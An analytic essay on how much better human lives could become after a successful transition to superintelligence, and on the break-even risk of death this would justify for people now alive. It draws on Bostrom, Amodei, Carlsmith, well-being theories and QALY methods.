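# How much better life could be after a successful AI transition, and how much risk that would justify for people alive now

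## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), gives a similar definition and lists the end of ageing and disease among the things a superintelligence might bring about. A superintelligence is aligned when it does what is good for people. The AI transition is the change from the present world to one with superintelligence. It might kill everyone now alive if it goes badly, but if it goes well, they might live for centuries, in better health and circumstances than anyone has yet enjoyed.

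For one person, this looks like a gamble. Take a woman with about forty years left to live. If she declines, she gets those forty years, some of the last ones probably in poor health, and then dies. If she accepts, she dies at once with some probability x, and otherwise gets a much longer and better life. Because neither choice is safe, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares the gamble to the decision facing a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. The surgery might kill him this week, but the disease will kill him if he declines it. Bostrom rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because a roulette player can escape the danger by putting the gun down.

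If the woman thinks only of herself, the largest x she should accept depends on how much better the long life would be for her.

### Good for a person

Prudential value is how good something is for a particular person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry distinguishes it from other kinds of value with two examples. The serenity of a Vermeer is a kind of goodness, but it isn't good for the painting. A gift to charity may be morally good and good for those it helps, but whether it is good for the giver is an open question. Similarly, a successful AI transition could be very good for the world but have no prudential value for someone who died the year before. Prudential value can also be negative, as in a life of unending agony, which is worse for the person living it than no life at all.

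The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry says that to prefer one option to another is, roughly, to find it more desirable or choiceworthy. People can prefer things that are bad for them. The philosopher Marina Moreno gives an extreme example in an early draft of *The (Im)possibility of Prudence*, where someone wants the whole of their own future to go badly. Getting what they want would not make their life better for them. More ordinary differences between what people say they prefer and what would benefit them matter more here. Bostrom mentions an old person who would gain from early superintelligence but wants it later for a grandchild's sake, and people who misjudge the risk or adjust their answers to sound respectable.

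Philosophers have long disputed what prudential value consists of, and they give three main answers. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain. In Jeremy Bentham's version, only duration and intensity count, so a long enough life of faint pleasure, such as an oyster might have, would be better than eighty rich human years. Many people would refuse that trade however long the oyster lived. Robert Nozick raised a different doubt with his experience machine, an imaginary device that would supply any experiences its user liked. He thought it would be a big mistake to plug in, because we want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them.

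Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well when they get what they want. Economists favoured this view because choices reveal preferences, whereas pleasure is hard to measure. But people can want things out of ignorance. A monk raised in a monastery may choose to stay only because he can't picture any other life, so some desire theorists instead define a good life by what the person would want if fully informed.

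Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Critics call this elitist. One reply is a hybrid view, which says the items on the list benefit only people who also enjoy or want them.

The size of the gain can depend on the theory of well-being. A simple hedonist would count centuries of contentment inside a simulation as an enormous gain, while someone whose list of goods includes real achievement might think it a poor one. But the calculation works the same way under all three theories. As Moreno (2025) points out, it requires only that we can assign levels of well-being to stretches of a life, compare those levels, and judge the life as a whole.

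### Measuring a life: hazard and quality

The traditional way to judge a life as a whole is to add up its levels of well-being over time. In Moreno's example, going to the dentist means a level of −5 now and +10 later, while skipping the visit means +10 now and −50 later. The totals are 5 and −40, so the patient should go. Some philosophers would average the levels instead, and others would minimize the greatest possible regret. Adding and averaging always agree when lives are equally long, but they can disagree sharply when the lengths are very different. Forty years at level 10 total 400 and a thousand years at level 9 total 9,000, yet the forty years have the higher average. Nearly all the calculations about AI and long life use addition, which is a substantive choice. Adding seems more natural than averaging, since few people would turn down extra good years because they lowered an average.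 But Moreno also proves that no rule for ranking lives can satisfy six conditions that each look modest, so adding must have some unwelcome consequence too.

We need to know how many years to expect before we can add them up. The hazard is the yearly chance of dying. If it stays constant at m, expected remaining life is 1/m years, for the same reason that someone rolling a die needs six rolls on average to get a six. A hazard of 2.5% gives forty years. Real hazards climb steeply with age, so a constant 2.5% is a simplification. The formula would fit best in a world without ageing.

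Gustafsson and Kosonen work out such a case in *Prudential Longtermism*. In 2019 about 0.13% of Americans aged 30 died within the year. Someone who kept that hazard for good could expect about 770 more years. Bostrom starts from healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, whose hazard is about 0.07%, and gets 1,400 years. A difference of 0.06 percentage points changes the result by more than 600 years, which is a reason to be wary of treating either figure as a forecast. Most people would also live for less time than the average. At 0.13% a year, half would die within about 530 years, 27% would reach a thousand, and roughly two in a million would reach ten thousand. Gustafsson and Kosonen add that their figure leaves out wars and global catastrophes.

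Years also differ in how good they are. Health economists account for this with the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is a year of life multiplied by a weight, where full health has weight 1 and being dead has weight 0. One way to find the weights is the time trade-off. *What if 0 is not equal to 0?* (Jakubczyk, 2022) illustrates this method with an imaginary respondent, Ross, who is indifferent between ten years in a very bad state of health and five years in full health. The bad state therefore has a weight of 0.5 for Ross, and ten years in it equal 5 QALYs.

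This scale stops at full health, whereas the hope for AI is that it will make lives better than health alone can make them today. Bostrom therefore gives present life a weight q0 and life after a successful transition a larger weight q1. The quality ratio, q1/q0, is how many times better a year would be. He multiplies years by quality as economists do, but without their interview evidence, because no one has lived at q1 and could say how many years they would trade for it.

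The standard model also treats living twice as long as twice as good. *Time and lexicographic preferences in the valuation of EQ-5D-Y*, a study of how people value health states, describes this as a special case. In the general model, the value of a life is L(T) × U(Q), where L(T) is the value of living T years and U(Q) is the quality of those years. The standard model sets L(T) equal to T. If each added year is worth less than the last, L(T) rises more and more slowly, which makes the prize smaller.

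### The break-even rule

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* summarizes expected utility theory as the view that people should choose the act with the highest expected utility.

Let A be the value of the rest of the woman's life if she declines the gamble, and B its value if she accepts and the gamble succeeds. Count death as 0. She dies with probability x and gets B with probability 1−x, so the gamble is worth

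(1−x) × B + x × 0 = (1−x)B.

She does better to accept when (1−x)B is greater than A. Dividing both sides by B gives 1−x > A/B, and rearranging gives

x < 1 − A/B.

The right-hand side is her break-even risk, the probability of death at which accepting and declining are equally good. If B is twice A, her break-even risk is 1 − 1/2, or 50%. If B is ten times A, it is 1 − 1/10, or 90%.

| B as a multiple of A | Break-even risk of death | Chance of success needed |
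|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 83% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 25% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% |
| 20 | 95% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Doubling the prize from 2A to 4A raises the threshold by 25 percentage points. Doubling it from 10A to 20A adds five points, and increasing it tenfold from 100A to 1,000A adds less than one. The threshold can never reach 100% while her present life is worth anything to her. Whether the prize is 1.2 or 10 times what she has therefore matters a great deal, but once it is ten or twenty times, disputes about how wonderful the future could be hardly affect the answer.

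If hazards and quality weights are constant, A is q0/m0 and B is q1/m1, where m0 and m1 are the hazards before and after the transition. The rule then becomes Bostrom's formula, x < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0). In his simplest case, remaining life expectancy is 40 years before the transition and 1,400 years after it, at equal quality, so the threshold is about 97%.

A and B are amounts of value, not numbers of years. Bostrom supposes that few people would accept a coin flip in which heads doubles their remaining lifespan and adds a year, and tails kills them immediately. If value were proportional to years, the rule would favor accepting the bet. People may value the added years less than the years they already expect to live, or they may dislike gambling with their well-being regardless of how much the added years are worth.

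Decision theorists often close this gap by definition. On the scale that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern devised in the 1940s, the numbers come from a person's choices between gambles, so "B is worth twice A" just means that she is indifferent between keeping A and accepting a 50% risk of death for a chance at B. The rule then can't be wrong, but it can't guide her beyond what her own choices already imply. If A and B instead measure how much well-being a life holds, the rule can guide her, but someone has to argue that a prudent person should be neutral about risks to her own well-being. Much of the disagreement over how much AI risk would be worth taking arises because writers interpret these numbers differently.

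### Why death counts as zero

*Drop Dead* (Sampson, Parkin and Devlin, 2020) traces the rule's zero for death to health indexes of the 1960s and 1970s. One of these, from 1970, defined death as absolute dysfunction, the bottom of a scale of what a person could do. Two years later another team kept death at zero but allowed negative values for fates worse than death. Sampson and colleagues call the choice of anchor arbitrary because a scale with equal intervals can put zero anywhere, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit put it at different temperatures. Other health economists derive the zero from the assumption that people should be indifferent between no years in good health and no years in bad health, because either way they get no years.

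Setting the value of death to zero doesn't change which gambles the rule accepts. If death had some other value D, the rule would be x < (B−A)/(B−D), with A and B measured on the same scale. Setting D to zero only means that A and B measure what the woman would lose by dying. *Euthanasia, religiosity and the valuation of health states* reports a worry that if being dead is not existing, there is no state to compare with a state of health. Measuring this way eases that worry, because the rule compares totals of future good and bad, and the total for someone with no future is zero.

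Sampson and colleagues distinguish *dead*, a state, from *death*, which can also mean the event of dying. The zero applies only to the state, so a frightening or painful end would still count against the gamble. The zero also leaves out a more serious possibility, that a failed transition might leave people alive in conditions worse than being dead. Suppose failure were as bad for the woman as her remaining forty years are good, so that D equals −A. Her break-even risk would fall from 50% to 33% when B is twice A, and from 90% to 82% when B is ten times A.

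But outsiders should be slow to decide which lives fall below zero. Schneider (2021) objects in *The QALY is ableist* that the negative weights now given to some health states come from the general public, while patients in those states usually find their lives well worth living. Failure might also be milder than the simple gamble assumes. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would make the tolerable risk of misalignment higher than the tolerable risk of death.

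### Whether, when and who

The break-even rule can be used to determine whether the gamble, at a given x, is better for this person than never taking it. It does not settle when to take the gamble or who may decide, though people often treat it as if it did.

The heart patient may be right to prefer surgery to no surgery, yet still be better off waiting for a more skilful surgeon. If the risk of death from the operation is 40% today and will be 20% next year, a break-even risk of 90% is no reason to operate today rather than wait. Choosing the best date takes a separate calculation, which weighs the lower risk of a later operation against the chance of dying before it.

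The patient decides whether to consent to a risk that falls on him, but launching a superintelligence would put everyone at risk together, and people's break-even risks differ. Suppose success would be worth 120 good years to anyone. Someone who could otherwise expect three good years should accept a risk of up to 97.5%, while someone who could expect sixty should accept no more than 50%. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should, other things equal, want superintelligence sooner than the comfortable and secure.

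Averaging the thresholds would not resolve the conflict, and even adding up the gains and losses is difficult. Jakubczyk points out that two people can both score death at 0 and full health at 1 even if one would lose more by dying than the other. The scores rank each person's own prospects, but we can't tell from them whether one person's unit is as large as another's.

Anyone adding up gains and losses must also decide whose to count. On a person-affecting view, as Gustafsson and Kosonen state it, one outcome cannot be better than another unless it is better for someone. Writers on AI risk commonly use a narrow version that counts only people who already exist. This version is broader than prudence, which concerns one person at a time, and narrower than an impersonal view, which would also count the future generations that extinction would prevent. Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view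 for his analysis, leaves the impersonal one for later work, and states that his results do not by themselves support any particular policy.

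## How much better a life could be

Suppose a successful transition gave the woman no extra years and only improved the forty she already expects. Her threshold would then depend only on the quality ratio, because the years cancel out of the break-even rule. People who write about utopia seldom put a number on that ratio. The lives they describe range from slightly better than hers to perhaps a thousand times better, with less evidence for the better ones.

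### Removing what makes life bad

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* gives the most down-to-earth picture. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, admits that AI executives who talk up the benefits can sound like propagandists. He imagines millions of AI systems, each smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, and guesses that they could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. About one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives perhaps half or more of the field's progress. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often years later than they could have, so he expects more talent to speed them up. He limits his estimate to roughly a tenfold speed-up because even a very clever experimenter has to wait for cells and patients to respond.

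The results he expects include preventing nearly all infectious disease, cutting cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, preventing Alzheimer's (though perhaps not repairing the damage in people who already have it), and extending the human lifespan to about 150 years. He says he didn't use a rigorous method to make the list.

Most of the gain would come from living longer. If the woman is forty and expects to reach eighty, a lifespan of 150 would leave her 110 years instead of 40, or 2.75 times as many. The break-even risk would then be 64%, even if the quality of those years didn't improve. Better health would add much less. If poor health gives the last ten of her forty remaining years a weight of 0.6, she has 36 QALYs ahead of her. Perfect health throughout would give her 40, or 1.11 times as many.

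Some frail old people put the gain lower than that. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, cites a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98. About 41% of them would give up no time in exchange for excellent health, and another 28% would give up at most one month in twelve. A patient who would give up exactly one month in twelve values a year in their current health at 11/12 of a year in excellent health, so excellent health would make the year only 9% better. Some patients may have disliked bargaining with their lives, in which case their answers understate how much illness lowers their quality of life. Still, the answers suggest that ending disease would lengthen most lives more than it would improve their quality.

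The improvement could be much larger for someone whose life is going badly now. Amodei thinks the same five to ten years could bring cures for most depression, schizophrenia, addiction and post-traumatic stress. If a year with severe depression has a weight of 0.1, a cure that raises it to 1 makes that year ten times better, without any utopian change. The ratio grows without limit as the present weight approaches zero. A large ratio can therefore result from a very bad present as easily as from a very good future. This means a reasonably happy person can learn very little about their own prospects from an argument that a ratio of 1,000 is possible for somebody.

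Amodei is less sure about poverty, because corruption and weak institutions are harder to solve with intelligence than problems in biology. In what he calls a dream scenario, poor countries grow by 20% a year. Ten years of that would multiply incomes by about six and take sub-Saharan Africa from around $2,000 a person to roughly where China is now. Each further dollar adds less to quality of life than the one before, so life would improve by less than six times. But a family that can't pay for food or medicine would still gain far more from the extra income than the woman would gain from perfect health.

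Amodei's most ambitious item is better experience for people who are already well. Many people have had moments of inspiration, love or meditative peace. These moments are much more frequent for some people than for others, and drugs can sometimes bring them on. Amodei infers that they could fill a larger part of ordinary life. A healthy year would then have a weight above 1, the maximum on the health economists' scale.

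### Extrapolating from the best moments

In *Actually possible*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) bases his whole argument on such moments. He first distinguishes two ways of imagining utopia. People who imagine a concrete utopia take the world they know, remove the problems and add more of the good parts. One of Carlsmith's friends hopes to sit on a giant pile of pizza and play video games all day. The blog Cold Takes gives a more ambitious example, an artwork in which the viewer lives through the first fifty years of a fictional person's life, including marriage.

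Carlsmith thinks these are too small, not that they would be unpleasant, and he borrows a comparison from Bostrom to explain why. If the great apes had debated whether to evolve into humans, they might have listed unlimited bananas among the advantages, which would have been correct but would have left out nearly all the others.

The alternative is what Carlsmith calls a sublime utopia, a future so far beyond us that we can't describe it. The danger is that nothing remains for anyone to want. To avoid this, he starts with the best experiences people have had and continues in the same direction. These experiences show that life can be at least that good, since it already has been for a few hours. They also depend on events in the brain, often small changes in its chemistry. The brain has some 100 billion neurons and runs on about 20 watts, far below what physics allows. Carlsmith concludes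 that minds could go much further in whatever direction ours move when we are most alive.

The first step is the strong one, and the time trade-off could put a rough number on it. Researchers could ask people how many ordinary days they would give up for one more day as good as their best. If the answer is five, a life made up of such days has a quality ratio of 5. The number would need some discounting, because people value their best days partly for what came of them (a marriage, a finished book) and partly because they were rare. Nobody knows whether the thousandth such day in a row would still be worth five ordinary ones.

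The last step is weaker, because the physics shows that very different minds are possible but not how much better off the people who had them would be. Nobody thinks a person with a 10% bigger brain has a 10% better life. Carlsmith acknowledges this gap and says that if he is wrong, he would expect the reason to be that human beings can't value anything very different in depth and intensity from what they have now.

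He considers *Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom, 2008) the best portrait of a sublime utopia. Bostrom writes as a possible future self of the reader, who asks the reader to remember a moment of bliss and then describes how the "soot" of ordinary life settled on it within the hour. The future self says that moment resembles life in utopia about as closely as the word "sun" written in yellow ink resembles the sun. Reaching utopia requires conquering ageing and disease, enlarging the mind, and raising well-being.

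Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" is weak evidence of how much better life could be, because he invented its narrator. But it does show that we have no one who has lived both a life like ours and a life in utopia, who would be the natural person to ask whether utopia is ten or a thousand times better.

### More capable minds

In "Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up", Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being with at least one central capacity far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology. The central capacities are staying healthy and active, thinking (which includes appreciating music and humour), and feeling. He argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be very good for most people alive now. He sets aside whether this is feasible, safe or good for society.

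His argument about thinking starts from people who already have more of a capacity than most. A gifted musician seems at least as keen to improve as somebody with no ear for music. Fame and money might explain this, so he imagines people in solitary confinement for life with books, paints and instruments, and guesses that the most talented would still work hardest at their talents. Money is different, since $100 means far less to a millionaire than to a pauper. If people keep finding further ability rewarding up to the top of the human range, he says, it would be odd for the rewards to stop exactly there.

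Bostrom says the evidence is anecdote and personal observation, and in a footnote he raises a good objection to it, that the gifted may have become gifted because they cared more to begin with. Even if he is right that the rewards of extra ability continue, each gain could add less than the last. He is not quite consistent about this, writing at one point that the benefit of extra ability seems to increase with ability, and in a footnote that it would be hard to tell whether it increases, decreases or stays the same. The answer matters a lot. If each doubling of the woman's abilities added a tenth of her life's present quality, ten doublings would make her about a thousand times more able but her life only twice as good.

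He compares our emotional lives to those of children, who can't see why adults make such a fuss about romantic love. Our brains may be unable to produce some emotions that we would prize if we had them. He concedes that emotional excellence might have a maximum and that the best-adjusted people might already be close to it, though he doubts this. Even then, most of us could improve a great deal, since some living people enjoy levels of well-being that the rest of us can hardly imagine. This last point is some of the best evidence in the paper, because it concerns people who exist.

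Bostrom's broadest argument is that human lives are a tiny part of the lives that more capable beings could lead, and he sees no reason why the best ones should all be human. He compares us to a tribe that has always lived in one narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge and sees plains, forests and a sea, and Bostrom thinks it would be strange if everything of value turned out to lie in the valley. This argument is hard to fault, because if posthumans can live any life we can and many more, their best life cannot be worse than our best. But it might be only slightly better, and by the same reasoning their worst life cannot be better than our worst. Bostrom accepts that some posthuman lives would be wretched.

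### Is there a ceiling?

Whether the quality of life can keep rising depends on what well-being is. For a hedonist, the limit is how intense a pleasure a mind can feel. Bostrom suspects that humans as they are now can't go far beyond their happiest states without becoming manic and losing touch with reality. A mind designed differently might feel much more pleasure and still function. Its limit would be higher than ours, but nobody can say how much higher because there is no unit for measuring pleasure.

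On desire theories of well-being, how much better a life could be depends on how satisfied desires are counted. If well-being is the share of a person's desires that come true, it stops at 100%, so someone who already has 80% of what she wants could improve her life by at most a quarter. If it is instead the total of satisfied desires, each weighted by its strength, she can raise it forever by acquiring and satisfying new ones. Derek Parfit imagined a harmless drug that gives no pleasure but leaves its user with an intense craving every morning, along with a free lifetime supply to satisfy it. The user's total would rise every day, but hardly anyone thinks her life would be improving. Counting only what a fully informed person would want avoids this problem, but then the limit depends on what that person would want, which we don't know.

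If well-being consists of a list of objective goods, each good may have its own limit. A person can always learn more, but close friendship takes time and attention, so a person probably can't have a thousand close friends. Some philosophers would go further and tie the whole list to human nature. Turning into a rhododendron doesn't make a thriving clover better off, so perhaps a thriving human can't gain by turning into something else. Bostrom replies that people, unlike plants, have interests that depend on what they care about. He adds that if the human good is the exercise of reason, as Aristotle's followers hold, greater powers of reasoning should be welcome.

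On the hybrid view, a life could run out of room either in the goods on the list or in the enjoyment of them.

Physics limits how much better a life could be under any theory of value. Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* that the value any decision can affect is finite unless current physics is badly wrong. Nothing travels faster than light, so the space and matter a civilisation can reach grow no faster than the cube of time. A finite region can also store only a finite amount of information, about 10^134 bits for the part of space around the Milky Way that we could reach in 100,000 years. Economic growth of 2% a year over the same period would multiply world output by 10^860, which they consider physically implausible even under very generous assumptions.

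These numbers are too large to constrain a single life in any way that matters here. A finite brain has a finite number of possible states, and on their reasoning one of those states, or several tied, must be best. But even if a billion states rank between the woman's present one and the best, the best may not be a billion times better, or even twice as good, because a ranking shows only the order of the states, not how much better one is than another.

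Sandberg and Manheim are more useful on claims that one good is infinitely better than another. John Stuart Mill thought that people who knew both would not trade certain higher pleasures for any amount of the lower ones. Someone might feel the same about a day in utopia, though unlike Mill's judges, they would not have experienced both. Sandberg and Manheim show that finite numbers can express such a preference when quantities are limited. If a life has room for at most 30,000 ordinary good days, valuing one utopian day at 30,001 of them ranks it above all the ordinary days a life could hold. A person who holds this view therefore needs a very large ratio, but not an infinite one.

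### Where the theories come apart

Theories of well-being largely agree today about what improves people's lives, so a doctor can treat a broken leg without deciding which theory is correct. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) explain in *No Easy Eutopia* that money, health and education help people on all of these theories, and that the goods on an objective list, such as friendship and knowledge, usually make people happier too.

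This agreement depends on our having little control over our own minds. With far more control, a hedonist could design a life of unbroken bliss that contains no friends, projects or understanding. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future full of such "happiness machines", which an objective-list theorist could see as having lost nearly everything of value. A hedonist might see a future of striving and scholarship as a waste of resources that could have gone into bliss. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) adds that as a life gets closer to pure bliss, it may contain fewer and fewer meaningful desires, so by a desire theorist's measure it stops improving and may get worse.

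In the woman's gamble, the same life can therefore have a very high ratio on one theory and a ratio below 1 on another. Suppose the bliss life scores 1,000 for a hedonist and 0.5 for somebody who cares about achievement. She can't simply average the two scores, because the theories don't share a unit. She could choose a mixed life with plenty of joy, real friends and things to discover, which might score 5 on every theory. That seems sensible for someone who isn't sure what well-being is, but it gives up the possible score of 1,000. It also matters whether she can change her mind, because if she chose the bliss life and the achievement theorist was right, she would be too contented to notice her mistake.

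Forethought allows that rival views of what makes a life good could agree on a long list of improvements before they diverge. They all count curing depression as an improvement, and probably also having more energy and more good days. These agreed improvements could take most people well above a ratio of 1.1. But the very high ratios require a life optimised for one thing, and the rival views don't agree on such a life.

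### Boredom, purpose and getting used to things

Bernard Williams gave the classic argument that an endless life would become boring in a 1973 essay about the heroine of a play by Karel Čapek. An elixir has kept her at the age of forty-two for three hundred years, and she has grown so cold and indifferent that she refuses another dose. Williams thought that anyone with a settled character would eventually have had every experience that could mean something to them. Her character could keep changing, but then it is unclear why she should look forward to that life as her own, which is a question about survival.

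Bostrom agrees that a very long life would become static or repetitive unless the mind kept growing. Čapek's heroine lived for three centuries with the same brain. A listener whose ear for music improved every decade would move on to new pieces, or at least hear new things in the old ones.

Bostrom returns to the problem at length in a later book, *Deep Utopia* (2024), where he asks what people would live for in a "solved world", in which machines do everything that needs doing and human nature itself can be redesigned. He also considers whether people with long lives would run out of interesting things. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* highlights his contrast between novelty, which may run out, and simple pleasures, which renew themselves even at the 162,330th cup of tea, or after about 444 years at one cup a day. The discussion convinced another reviewer, in Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia*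 (2024), that they were confused about the subject, which seems reasonable.

If Bostrom is right about the tea, quality of life would decline and then level off, so a single figure for q1 would be misleading. For example, if the first century of a thousand-year life were ten times as good as life today and the other nine centuries were twice as good, the average would be 2.8 times as good as life today.

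Boredom is also a feeling, and people who can redesign their minds could eliminate it. Astral Codex Ten observes that they could make themselves fascinated by a grain of sand. This may seem like cheating, because the fascination would be real but the sand would be no different. Someone who thinks a good life involves attention to things that deserve it has good reason to object, though a hedonist has none.

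Purpose raises a similar problem. In a review of *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) explains Bostrom's distinction between shallow redundancy, where machines take over people's jobs, and deep redundancy, where they take over nearly everything else that people do for a reason. For example, tiny robots could train your muscles while you sleep, and edits to your brain could teach you Greek by morning.

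Amodei thinks people would cope. He might spend a day trying to cycle up a mountain faster, and it doesn't bother him that someone somewhere is much better at it. This is a good answer to the worry about being outdone, but a weaker one to deep redundancy, because in a solved world he could become faster overnight without training. Training would then be pointless, though the ride might still be worth taking.

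Bostrom replies that AI could set people challenging tasks, which he calls artificial purpose. Or a friend could ask for something that only you can give, an idea that Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* lists as the "gift of purpose". This seems more meaningful than an invented task, because a machine couldn't give it in your place. On the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to produce value in the world, which people in a solved world could not do. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate what is good, which they could do better than we can. Even if their lives lacked meaning, pleasure and beauty might make up for it.

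Hammerton objects that Bostrom never says how to weigh these goods against each other, and the ratio depends on how that is done. Suppose pleasure and meaning each score 1 in a life today, and utopia multiplied pleasure by 100 but cut meaning to a tenth. If the value of a life is the average of the two scores, the ratio is about 50. If it is their product, the ratio is 10. If meaning fell to a two-hundredth instead, the average would barely change, but the product would be 0.5, which is worse than today. Moorhouse and MacAskill favour a product when they evaluate the future as a whole, because one serious flaw can spoil it. The same may well be true of a single life, since most people would not call a delightful but completely pointless life half good.

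People tend to get used to both good and bad circumstances, and this adaptation weakens the modest hopes for a better life more than the extravagant ones. It helps explain why patients usually rate their lives higher than outsiders do. Bostrom's posthuman paper gives the example of paraplegia, and also cites a survey of 60,000 adults in 40 countries in which life satisfaction rose slightly between the twenties and the eighties, even though pleasant feelings became less common. If people can stay satisfied while their health declines, they may not become much more satisfied when it improves. However, the ratings could hide a change of standards, since a woman of eighty might give an 8 to a life that she would have given a 5 at thirty. Objective-list theories of well-being also count good health and knowledge as benefits even when people have stopped noticing them.

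Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" responds to the problem of adaptation by proposing that we redesign our minds, which are not built for lasting bliss. A redesigned mind might be motivated by differences between good and better experiences instead of by pleasure and pain. The letter also warns that every emotion has a function and that fools will build fools' paradises. If adaptation is as strong as it seems, better circumstances alone won't make people much happier for long. That would require redesigning the mind, which nobody has tried.

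### What ratio each argument can support

For a healthy person in a rich country, the cures Amodei predicts could make life about 1.1 times as good as it is now. This is the best-supported estimate, and it would justify a 9% risk of death if the person would live equally long either way. For people who are very ill, severely depressed or destitute, the same cures and economic growth could make life twice as good, and in the worst cases ten times as good. The evidence for these larger gains is nearly as strong.

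A healthy person's life could become twice as good if her ordinary days are half as good as days she could have all the time. This is believable, because some people seem to live at that level already, and every theory of well-being could approve of the change. But she would have to not get used to it, or someone would have to learn how to prevent that. For her life to become ten times as good, she would have to value each of her best days as much as ten ordinary ones and sustain days that good for decades, or else rely on abilities and emotions that no one has had. Carlsmith and Bostrom make a tenfold improvement conceivable, but they don't show that it is likely.

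Only the sublime utopia, or a preference like Mill's, would make a happy person's life 1,000 times better. The arguments for so large a gain show only that we can't rule it out. One way to test the number is to imagine a potion that kills 998 of every 1,000 people who drink it and gives the other two as many years in utopia as they would otherwise have lived. Anyone who thinks utopia would be 1,000 times better, and who is neutral about risk, should drink it. Someone who would refuse may be averse to risk, or may not really believe that utopia would be 1,000 times better.

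A very large number can dominate an expected value even when it has weak support. Suppose the woman is 99% sure that success would make her years 1.1 times as good, and gives a 1% chance that it would make them 1,000 times as good. Her expected ratio is 0.99 × 1.1 + 0.01 × 1,000, or about 11, so the 1% chance raises her break-even risk from 9% to 91%. If she accepted a 90% risk, she would probably die, and if she lived, there would be a 99% chance that her years were only 10% better.

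## The view that even a high risk can be worth taking

If the cures that Amodei predicts improved the woman's life without lengthening it, her break-even risk would rise to 9%. In "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence", Bostrom starts by assuming instead that a successful transition would make her life much longer but no better. Her break-even risk is then 97%.

### An unsafe baseline

Bostrom answers people who think that even a small chance of killing everyone is intolerable. His main example is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban on developing advanced AI. He replies that everyone will die even if nobody builds it, though not all at once. About 170,000 people die every day. He adds that new technologies other than AI will probably make the world more dangerous.

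This reply works better for a person than for humanity, because if the woman declines the gamble, she will almost certainly be dead within a century, but humanity may survive. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. Spreading safety techniques may therefore not always make the world safer, since a selfish developer who would hold back at a 98% risk might go ahead once better techniques had cut it to 90%.

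In a May 2026 interview that Futurism quotes, Steven Levy of *Wired* pointed out to Bostrom that if AI kills everyone, there will also be no more births. Bostrom answered that he had been very concerned about that, but that his paper is about what would be best for people who already exist.

The heart patient in Bostrom's analogy expects to live several more months without an operation. His risk of dying on any given day is small, but it rises and adds up, while surgery concentrates the danger into one day.

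The break-even rule treats the woman's decision and the patient's as the same if the proportions match. Surgery that gave a patient seventeen and a half years instead of six months would multiply his remaining life by 35, and so would exchanging the woman's forty years for 1,400. Many people would still see a difference, because he is risking half a year and she is risking about half a normal lifetime. Whether they are right depends on how much later years are worth compared with earlier ones.

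The patient also has better information. His surgeon can tell him how many people have died during bypass operations, but nobody has launched a superintelligence before, so any value for x is a judgement.

### Where the 1,400 years and the 97% come from

Bostrom gets his 1,400 years by supposing that medicine could keep everyone's annual risk of death at 0.07% indefinitely (1/0.0007 is about 1,400). That is roughly the risk for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, where between 0.05% and 0.08% of them die each year, mostly from external causes such as accidents. To estimate how many years people have left without superintelligence, he subtracts the median age of the world's population (a little over 30) from life expectancy at birth (about 73) and rounds the result to 40.

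By the break-even rule, a launch raises life expectancy when

(1−x) × 1,400 > 40.

The risk of death, x, must therefore be below 34/35, or about 97.1%.

The threshold changes little when either input is adjusted. An annual hazard of 0.05% would give a life expectancy of 2,000 years and a threshold of 98%, while a hazard of 0.08% would give 1,250 years and 96.8%. The forty-year figure is probably too low, because anyone who has reached 30 has already escaped the risk of dying in childhood, but raising it to fifty lowers the threshold only to 96.4%. When a reader complained that the 1,400-year figure seemed arbitrary, Bostrom agreed that it was somewhat arbitrary and said he had chosen it to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk from AI is high.

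In a November 2026 interview, Bostrom said that 1,200 to 1,400 years might be a conservative lower bound (IBTimes UK, *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans*). Superintelligence could also reduce the accidents and infections that kill young people now. But the figure is a lower bound only if medicine stops ageing altogether. On Amodei's guess of a 150-year lifespan, a forty-year-old would have 110 years left and a threshold of 64%. The result therefore depends much more on whether ageing ends than on how long people would live without ageing.

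Given this arithmetic, the choice between surgery and Russian roulette as an analogy may also matter less than it seems. Suppose someone offered the woman, who otherwise has forty years left, 1,400 years of life for surviving one turn of Russian roulette. With bullets in five of the six chambers, her risk of death would be 83%, which is below the break-even level of 97%, so by that rule she should play. Russian roulette is normally a bad bet mainly because the player wins so little. Bostrom's argument depends on a large prize and a short life without it, and he uses the comparison with surgery to remind people that both apply to them.

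### When the quality of life matters

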